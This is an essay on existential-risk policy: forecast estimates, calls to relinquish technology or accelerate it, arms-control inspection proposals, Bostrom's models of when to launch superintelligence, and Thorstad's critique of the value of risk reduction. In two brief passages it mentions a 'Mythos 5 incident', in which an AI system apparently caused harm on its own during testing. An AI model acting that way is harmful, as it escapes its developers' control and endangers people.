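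The estimates are not independent either. Many of the people who make them know one another, and the tournament's organizers gave participants a list of seven earlier figures for AI, four of which were exactly 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same text, so their agreement probably reflects what people have written.

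Vague questions also make the estimates hard to interpret. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave about a one in three chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad", but "bad" could mean many things short of extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's 10% estimate for "unaligned" AI may or may not include an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant.

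The format of a question can affect the answer more than its content does. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the question. In another version, which asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was one in 15 million. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he had made up his own 10% estimate and would give different numbers if asked again, though experts' answers presumably vary less than the public's.

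In reply to Ord, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, but he asked readers not to take the figure very seriously. He published it to show how far he disagreed with Ord and which assumptions caused the disagreement. Numbers are useful for this because two people can both call a risk "low" when their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a stronger defence, starting with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers who opposed the 1986 launch had no large set of trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about a risk is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is small enough.

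A government's spending decisions can imply an upper limit on the probability of extinction, even if officials refuse to name one. Suppose a programme costing $8 billion would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. If it rejects the programme because of its cost, it is acting as though the risk were below one in 100,000.

This reply does not make any particular estimate accurate. It is also open to the objection that almost any expense could be justified by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. Exact figures may matter less than the arguments about them suggest. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at only 0.38%, but when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, they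 gave AI the largest share.

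## Giving up dangerous technologies, pressing ahead, or changing their order

In the spring of 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed stopping some kinds of research. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, cited John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction and Kurzweil's view that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", and found neither encouraging. He was not against technology in general. He had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language, and his essay appeared in *Wired*, a magazine that usually welcomed new inventions. He became uneasy in 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him say that people were going to become robots or merge with them.

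Joy mainly worried about who would be able to cause a disaster. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials, secret information and large factories, so for decades only governments could do it. He expected that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, that companies would spread this knowledge for profit, and that the products could copy themselves.

Joy considered two other ways out. Some people wanted to settle other planets quickly, but he objected that this would leave most of humanity behind and that the danger might follow the settlers. Drexler had suggested a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He expected shields against engineered organisms or robots to arrive too late and to be at least as dangerous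 as what they were meant to stop. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

His precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. The weapons would have taken enormous effort to invent, but terrorists or hostile states could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer not inventing them. This argument is better than most for disarmament because it can hold even if nobody else disarms. But it works best for a country well ahead of its rivals, and for weapons that have no civilian use.

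Joy knew that his three technologies had many civilian uses. He wrote that a ban is harder to check when forbidden work is harder to tell from permitted work, and that this ban would need inspections on an unprecedented scale. Companies would lose some secrets and everyone would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to follow a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they would suffer greatly for it, but he never specified which experiments should stop.

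### The transhumanists reply

Max More answered Joy in May 2000, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He thought six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised cures, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. If only responsible people stopped, everyone else would still have the technology, and nobody would have built defences against it. Freitas and Merkle made the same argument about nanotechnology in 2004. They expected attempts to block the research to fail and to slow mainly the people working on protection.

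Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up a few especially dangerous things and continuing with the rest. Freitas's proposed moratorium on free-living replicators was one example. Max More accepted fine-grained relinquishment as a voluntary measure but expected careless developers to ignore it, so he wanted open societies to stay ahead by developing the technology faster.

Hughes (2007) recalls in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that, despite their disagreements, Joy and Kurzweil jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus genome in 2005, which they considered a recipe for bioterrorism. They wanted to restrict knowledge, as Joy had proposed, but only this specific piece of it.

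In his argument about disarming the responsible, More assumes that the irresponsible would get the technology anyway. They might, but well-funded and fairly careful laboratories tend to do the hardest early research, which others copy. If those laboratories stop, the careless slow down too. A partial ban therefore helps if those who ignore it depend heavily on published work, but it does harm if defenders needed that work more than attackers did.

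Bostrom also doubted in 2002 that bans would work, but he drew a very different conclusion. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals does most of its good even if some people break it, whereas a single breach of a ban on replicators could be fatal. A hypothetical ban with a 99% chance of holding in any one year would have only about a 60% chance of holding for fifty years.

He imagined a laboratory building the first assembler when plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet and no defence existed. He argued that governments should restrict assemblers until a defence was ready and press reluctant countries to join. If persuasion failed, they should use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. In his view, developing the technology without regulation would itself be an act of aggression and would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random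 directions. He thought it might be right to compensate the people of the attacked country.

More had already called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia". Bostrom's conclusion follows from his scenario, but a real government would have to be sure it was in that scenario. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of mobile bioweapons laboratories that turned out not to exist.

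More also thought relinquishment was unethical. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, which kills people one at a time and so attracts little protest. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad and belief requires little sacrifice. In his view, Joy had left out the harm relinquishment would do to billions of people whose illnesses the new technologies might cure. More added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because mere survival was not enough. Few people outside the movement would accept that, but his argument against relinquishment does not depend on it.

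### The proactionary principle

In 2004, after an Extropy Institute summit whose keynote participants included Freitas and Kurzweil, More turned his objection into a general rule. *The Proactionary Principle* was his response to the precautionary principle, versions of which appear in many environmental treaties. Under a strong version, anyone proposing an activity that might harm health or the environment has the burden of proof, and governments should take precautions even before science has established cause and effect.

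More complained that the precautionary principle counts the harm technology may do and ignores the harm people suffer without it. He thought the principle would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. Under his own principle, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They have to estimate what people would lose, judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and keep any restriction in proportion to the danger. A later version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds that decision-makers should listen to everyone affected and arrange in advance to reconsider their decision.

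Counting lost benefits is an improvement. If a regulator delays a good medicine by five years, some people die for lack of it, and their deaths matter as much as those caused by a bad medicine, even though nobody can identify them.

The principle is much less helpful about extinction. More gave priority to known threats over hypothetical ones, near threats over distant ones, irreversible harms, and measures with the highest expected value, and these rules can conflict. Suppose one problem is certain to kill 1,000 people and another has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion. The second has priority under the rules on irreversibility and expected value, since it would kill 800,000 people on average, but the first has priority because it is the known threat. More also wanted people to learn by acting, as they did with X-rays, where early users suffered burns and cancers and later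 ones took precautions. Nobody can learn from extinction this way, which was one of Bostrom's reasons for treating existential risks as a separate category.

People's views on the burden of proof also tend to depend on what they stand to gain. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) makes this point about fossil fuels, where companies profit from acting quickly and do not bear the full cost of pollution, while people worried about their water would rather wait.

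### Hughes's inspectors

James Hughes, a sociologist who had run the World Transhumanist Association, agreed with Joy about the dangers and with More about bans, but he did not trust companies, professional codes or individual governments to deal with the dangers alone. He thought codes of conduct could buy time, but companies would spend little on defences because preventing a catastrophe that may never happen would bring little profit. Even when the American government set aside billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, it struggled to interest drug companies.

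Hughes wanted treaties that would allow useful research to continue but let inspectors into laboratories everywhere. Countries that refused would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. His nearest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees peaceful nuclear power while looking for secret weapons programmes. He also wanted to use Freitas's infrared satellites and the Harvard biologist George Church's proposal for controlling machines that make DNA to order. Each machine would carry an electronic locator and be designed not to produce dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would sell only to approved laboratories. A tax on the companies that profited would pay for research into defences.

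Hughes admitted that arms control had a poor record. Neither the United States nor Russia had accepted "anytime, anywhere" nuclear inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, one of Joy's hopeful examples, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. In 2001 the United States pulled out of talks on adding inspections, citing the need to protect company secrets and its own biodefence research. Hughes thought a strong world agency would be as hard to create as it had been in 1947, when Einstein called for one, but he saw no other choice.

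He expected AI to be the hardest technology to police because its researchers would not need an identifiable facility. For now this is wrong, because companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a small biology laboratory. Better algorithms could change that by letting people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

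Bostrom thought governments had a better chance of changing the order in which technologies arrive than of stopping any of them. In 2002 he named this policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biology, for example, funders would favour vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, while governments tried to delay new weapons. A technology that helped attackers and defenders equally would make no difference to security unless a responsible country got it first.

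Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early, before nanotechnology. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, whatever they did. Once it existed, it could reduce other dangers, for instance by quickly designing defences against replicators, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed that nanotechnology might be worth having first in one case, if uploading human minds is a safer route to superintelligence than programming an artificial one, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

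The argument is easier to check with numbers, all invented here. If superintelligence has a chance *s* of causing an existential catastrophe, nanotechnology has a chance *n*, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *n*).

| Case | Superintelligence | Nanotechnology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helps with the other | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Superintelligence comes first and helps with defences | 20% | 2% | 21.6% |
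| The same, but developers hurry and take less care | 30% | 2% | 31.4% |
| Nanotechnology comes first, and the extra years make superintelligence safer | 10% | 10% | 19% |

In the second row Bostrom is right, but in the third, hurrying adds more risk than the better order removes. With these figures, putting superintelligence first is worthwhile only if hurrying leaves its risk below about 26.5%. The last row illustrates a different objection. Bostrom was right that nanotechnology itself would do little to make AI safe, but researchers might make it much safer if they used the years of waiting well.

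Bostrom's argument is also much weaker if nanotechnology is not very dangerous. Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of a nanotechnological catastrophe at 0.01%, so removing that risk would justify adding at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk from AI. Engineered diseases and wars still give some reason to want a helpful superintelligence soon, but they are not the danger Bostrom stressed.

### The cost of delay to people alive now

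In 2002 Bostrom also raised the possibility that a long delay would itself be a disaster for people already alive. He returned to this problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist.

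The simplest version of his model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without one, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If success would bring only 60 more years, the limit is 33%.

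Waiting makes sense if researchers are making the launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly rate of death now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of launching today, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that risk. Life expectancy is highest after a delay of

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay if this is negative. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a successful launch, so the wait also costs about two points. The best delay is only eight months. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rounded.

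| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when research is fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is slow, because waiting achieves little.

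Small changes to the assumptions greatly alter some of these results. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best plan in the table is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best plan is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom also took people's caution into account, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He used a standard estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose value. In the simplest comparison, this lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

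In a fuller version, Bostrom assumed that safety research would go fastest just after developers had a system capable enough to launch, when they could study the system itself and use it to help. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for some months or a few years before launch, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pauses became somewhat shorter when he assumed that the death rate doubles before launch, for instance because systems near that stage help people make new biological weapons. The Mythos 5 incident happened during testing, so a system may also do harm on its own before launch.

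The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who has written about AI risk for years, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse this view on its own. The online version of the paper adds that he set aside the analysis from humanity's point of view, which might never get done. Haggstrom replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

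The best delay is much longer when future generations count. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year (an invented figure) until a successful superintelligence removes them. That rate then replaces the 2.5% death rate in the formula, and *m*₁ becomes zero. If the risk from AI is again 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 29 years. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), found a similar gap. In its model, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

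Haggstrom's other objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. He thinks most people would be baffled by accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built a superintelligence. The omission is serious, though waiting for a vote also imposes a choice on some people. By Bostrom's reckoning, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and many of the old and sick would die before the majority decided.

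### Calls to halt and calls to accelerate

Joy's proposal has returned, now limited to AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The ban on research would limit knowledge, as Joy wanted. Researchers at the institute also drafted an international agreement that would cap the computing power used in training and verify the cap by tracking AI chips.

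Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. This is a form of differential technological development in which human enhancement comes before AI.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The requirement for public support is close to what Haggstrom wants. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

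Bostrom fears that a badly designed pause could do more harm than no pause. Research might move into military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended, or the pause might never end. He would prefer a leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the leaders are only a few months ahead, which leaves little time. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. That would be a modest version of what Hughes proposed.

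Accelerationists, by contrast, want to develop AI as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. In 2025 his firm helped fund a political campaign group that opposes strict regulation of AI. A quarter of a century earlier, More had made the argument about lost lives against Joy, although he gave more attention to the dangers.

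More and Kurzweil have changed their minds least among the older transhumanists. Both opposed an open letter of March 2023 whose signatories asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Kurzweil objected that companies and countries that agreed to stop might fall behind those that did not. He had made much the same argument to Joy.

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes Bostrom's new paper as a striking change from the precaution of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The change is smaller compared with his position in 2002, when he already thought it desirable to get superintelligence early. His main reason then was that it would help with other existential risks, while in 2026 it is that people are dying.

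Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to find a position between the two camps. In 2023 he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which is close to Bostrom's differential technological development but puts more weight on spreading power widely. Developers would speed up work on better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, which protect people without giving anyone control over others. In January 2025 he added a possible emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment.

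Defensive acceleration avoids many of the problems of a ban, because developing defences such as vaccines does not require stopping anyone else's work. It is harder to apply to AI, because a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Whether it favours defence may depend on who gets to use it first.

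## Why found research centres on existential risk

Joy's relinquishment, Bostrom's reordering of technologies and Buterin's defensive acceleration all depend on knowing which technologies are dangerous, how soon they will arrive and what would protect people. In 2002 Bostrom thought that hardly anyone was trying to find out. He wrote that scholars had done more work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He insisted that the field really did need more research, though he admitted that researchers always conclude this about their own field.

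Nick Bostrom's argument for preventing existential risk starts from the size of the loss. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) illustrates this with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so the survivors of the first war might still have nearly all of history ahead of them. With a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more, so Parfit's ranking depends on counting the people who would never be born.

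Extinction also rules out learning from mistakes. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by seeing what went wrong, and their laws, habits and fears come from that experience. Bostrom argued that existential risks require foresight instead, and a willingness to pay for precautions against something that has never happened. His argument holds for the final disaster, but less so for the events leading up to it. Investigators learned a good deal from the Mythos 5 incident, which killed nobody. Foresight matters most for dangers that would give no warning, such as an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill.

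Markets underfund this kind of protection. Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot stop anyone from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for others. Safety from extinction is a public good for the whole world. Suppose a defence costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to people now alive (both figures are invented). A country with 4% of the world's population gets $40 billion of the benefit, so it will not pay for the whole defence itself, although the world as a whole should.

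Future generations would also benefit from efforts to reduce existential risk, which makes the shortfall in those efforts worse. Bostrom remarks that they would pay the present generation astronomical sums for a little more effort if they could. Even a world government that served everyone alive would have no reason to consider their interests.

Existential risk also does not fit within any one university department. Judging how dangerous engineered diseases are requires biology to see what is possible, and politics and economics to see who might create them and what would stop those people. Some of the theory is missing as well, such as a settled way to correct for observation selection effects.

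In 2013 Bostrom replaced his earlier comparison to dung fly research with a chart based on Scopus, a database of academic papers. It showed fewer papers on "human extinction" than on dung beetles, *Star Trek* or zinc oxalate, a chemical compound. The chart is vivid but measures neglect badly, because researchers who model the spread of smallpox or the climate after a nuclear war may never write the words "human extinction". Even if a field is neglected, that is a reason to enter it only if people can make progress in it.

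The premise that AI risk is neglected is less true now than it was in 2015. According to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Governments now run institutes that test AI models, and the companies that build them employ their own safety researchers.

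### From more research to a centre

None of this yet requires a research centre. A foundation could simply offer grants to biologists, computer scientists and philosophers where they already work.

Bostrom feared that established disciplines would use new money to study minor dangers with familiar methods and neglect superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology and totalitarianism. Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, describes the same problem. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious place in one discipline, and the institute started with none of these.

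Short grants added to the difficulty. In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes wrote about less relevant subjects to bring in money. They also had to produce papers that other academics would recognize. This need for academic recognition affected hiring too, because outside faculty sat on the appointment panels. Sandberg quotes one member's complaint that the institute did such work because it lacked unrestricted money, and that private donors might then hold the work against it.

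A centre with long-term funding can employ people for years on a question that may lead nowhere. In an ordinary department, a young philosopher who spent three years on nanotechnology might have little to show the next hiring committee. A centre can also put philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists in the same building.

Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its staff looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted other researchers and then left it to them. In automation, for example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in an Oxford programme that began in 2011, found a new way to estimate which jobs machines might take over. Their work led to the famous (and, according to Sandberg, misunderstood) claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk. Other programmes at the university then took up the subject.

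A dedicated centre shelters researchers from the pressures that push them towards safe topics, but those pressures also expose weak work to people who know the field well. Colleagues who have all chosen to study extinction are less likely to tell one another that it is improbable.

Grants can also work better than Bostrom feared. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute for research on risks from AI. GiveWell reports that more than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total, so plenty of academics were willing to do the work if it was funded. But by then a few small institutes had spent years working out the questions, which is what Sandberg's greenhouse was supposed to do.

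### Counting future lives

Bostrom's case for putting existential risk ahead of almost everything else rests on an estimate, in *Astronomical Waste*, of how many lives are lost if humanity settles space late (Bostrom, 2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a computer built around one star with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. A century's delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second. His more cautious estimate, which does not assume that computers can have experiences, allows ten billion biological people per star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

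Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although the loss from delay seems to call for the fastest possible progress. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a century's delay wastes a tiny share of that time, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Over a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk carries the same expected loss as a delay of ten million years. He noted that the priority of safety is less clear for anyone who cares only about people already alive, the case he modelled in 2026.

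By 2013 he could make the argument without space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, and a billion people can live on it at any one time for about a century each, the future holds

(10⁹ years × 10⁹ people) / 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives.

If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves an average of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom bases maxipok on this reasoning. It is his rule of thumb that people should maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster.

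Bostrom then tried a future of 10⁵² digital lives, to which he gave only a 1% chance of being possible, and a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He valued this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. His own inputs multiply to 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. (With numbers this large, the slip makes no difference to his conclusion.)

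He openly stated his moral assumptions, which were that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption because someone who never exists does not miss anything.

Bostrom also had reasons for preventing extinction that do not put a number on how bad it would be. The philosopher Robert Adams regards the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves some loyalty, and people may owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. Such reasons make extinction very bad and support research on it, but they do not show that a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs a billion lives.

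### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, who also doubts the intelligence explosion, granted Bostrom's moral assumptions but disputed his arithmetic. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on humanity lasting a billion years. Thorstad argued that people who think extinction is likely this century therefore need to explain why the risk will later fall.

Thorstad's simplest model, which he took from Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

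*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk without changing the risk in later centuries. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which is *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all later centuries. The chance of surviving rises by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save.

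For example, halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v* if the risk is 20%, and from 49*v* to 49.5*v* if it is 2%. Both gains equal half the value of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*.

Under the model, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk is worth 10⁻⁸ × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century. With a billion lives per century and a risk of 20%, the cut is worth 50 lives, compared with the hundred million in Bostrom's result.

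Thorstad looked for ways to increase the estimated gain from reducing risk. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If the values grow as 4*v*, 9*v* and so on, it gains 4.5*v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever, with no growth in value, would gain only five-ninths of *v*.

It helps much more to assume that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in which a civilization has dangerous technology and has not yet learned to control it. Suppose this period lasts *N* centuries and the risk then drops to a lower level *s*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk now gains

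*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than *v*, while the second covers the safe ones and can be enormous. The table gives some of Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
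| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The case for founding these centres requires the dangerous period to be short. Someone with a 20% chance of dying each day has good reason to take care if the danger lasts a weekend. If it lasts a year, taking care today achieves almost nothing, because one of the other days will almost certainly be fatal.

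The later risk must also be as low as about one in ten million per century for humanity to expect to last a billion years. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk that low, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is worth about 80 million lives, close to his original figure.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, because new technology created the danger and more is coming. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, for example by acting as one instead of as rival countries. But a country with 5% of the world's people would then care about twenty times as many people as before, and the argument requires a much larger change.

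The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most of the dangers people fear come from technology. It also assumes that people will spend the right amount on safety, a global public good, and Bostrom's own argument gives reason to doubt that.

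Bostrom gave more specific reasons to expect safety eventually. Once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. A civilization that has already developed nearly every possible technology has few dangerous ones left to find, and it would have superintelligent advisers. These are good reasons to expect the risk to be low eventually, but none guarantees that it will be low within two centuries.

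Superintelligence might reduce existential risk sooner. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated for one paper, which leaves a large gap, since Bostrom wanted superintelligence early partly because it could reduce other risks.

Reducing this century's risk could be very valuable even if the risk in later centuries never fell, provided the value of a century soon rose sharply. By Bostrom's 2003 figures, computers around a single star could run about 10¹⁵ times as many minds as there are people today. If humanity built them within five centuries and still faced a 20% risk in every century for ever, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth tens of trillions of centuries like this one. This conclusion depends on accepting both that the computers are possible and that the minds in them would matter as much as people do.

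Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identified three errors that people often make when calculating the value of reducing existential risk, and argued that correcting them might lower that value enough to threaten the case for reducing the risk.

A research centre could still be an excellent investment in Thorstad's simplest model. If a century contains ten billion lives, removing a millionth of this century's risk is worth 10,000 lives. A centre that did this with $10 million would spend $1,000 per life saved. Removing only a trillionth of the risk would be worth a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. The value of a centre then depends on how much risk it removes, which nobody knows to within a factor of thousands.

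### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Bostrom's largest numbers raise a problem that better evidence would not solve. Suppose someone can either save a billion people for certain or take a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰. The gamble saves ten billion on average, so anyone who maximizes expected value must take it. Most people would save the billion. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of enormous gains override everything else. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved issues for theories that add up value.

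Ignoring every chance below some threshold does not work well either. The chance of dying on any one car journey is tiny, so a driver who ignored it would never wear a seat belt, even though the danger adds up over a lifetime. Similarly, one research grant may barely affect the risk of extinction, but a thousand might affect it noticeably.

In practice, nobody can estimate a change in risk of 10⁻²⁰, or even tell whether it is an increase or a decrease. An article about a dangerous virus might persuade a government to stockpile vaccines or give somebody the idea of making the virus. Multiplying such a change by 10⁵⁰ lives gives a huge number that could be positive or negative.

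The argument for founding research centres is much easier to defend when it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. If the risk of existential catastrophe this century is close to Ord's estimate of one in six, and the whole field could remove a hundredth of that risk, it would have a one in 600 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people routinely pay to avoid smaller risks than that.

### Whether research makes anyone safer

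GiveWell's reviewers admitted in 2015 that it was hard to know in advance whether research on AI risk would reduce it. They thought the largest dangers were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers, who would understand the technology better, might make early efforts redundant.

The reviewers still leaned towards starting early. Many AI researchers had estimated a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs within ten years, and the field of safety research might take longer than that to mature. Work on long-term dangers might also help with nearer ones, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

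AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the advice to start early looks sound. It is harder to show that the early work made anyone safer. According to Hubinger, Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence a quarter of a century after *Creating Friendly AI*. The situation might be worse without the research, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

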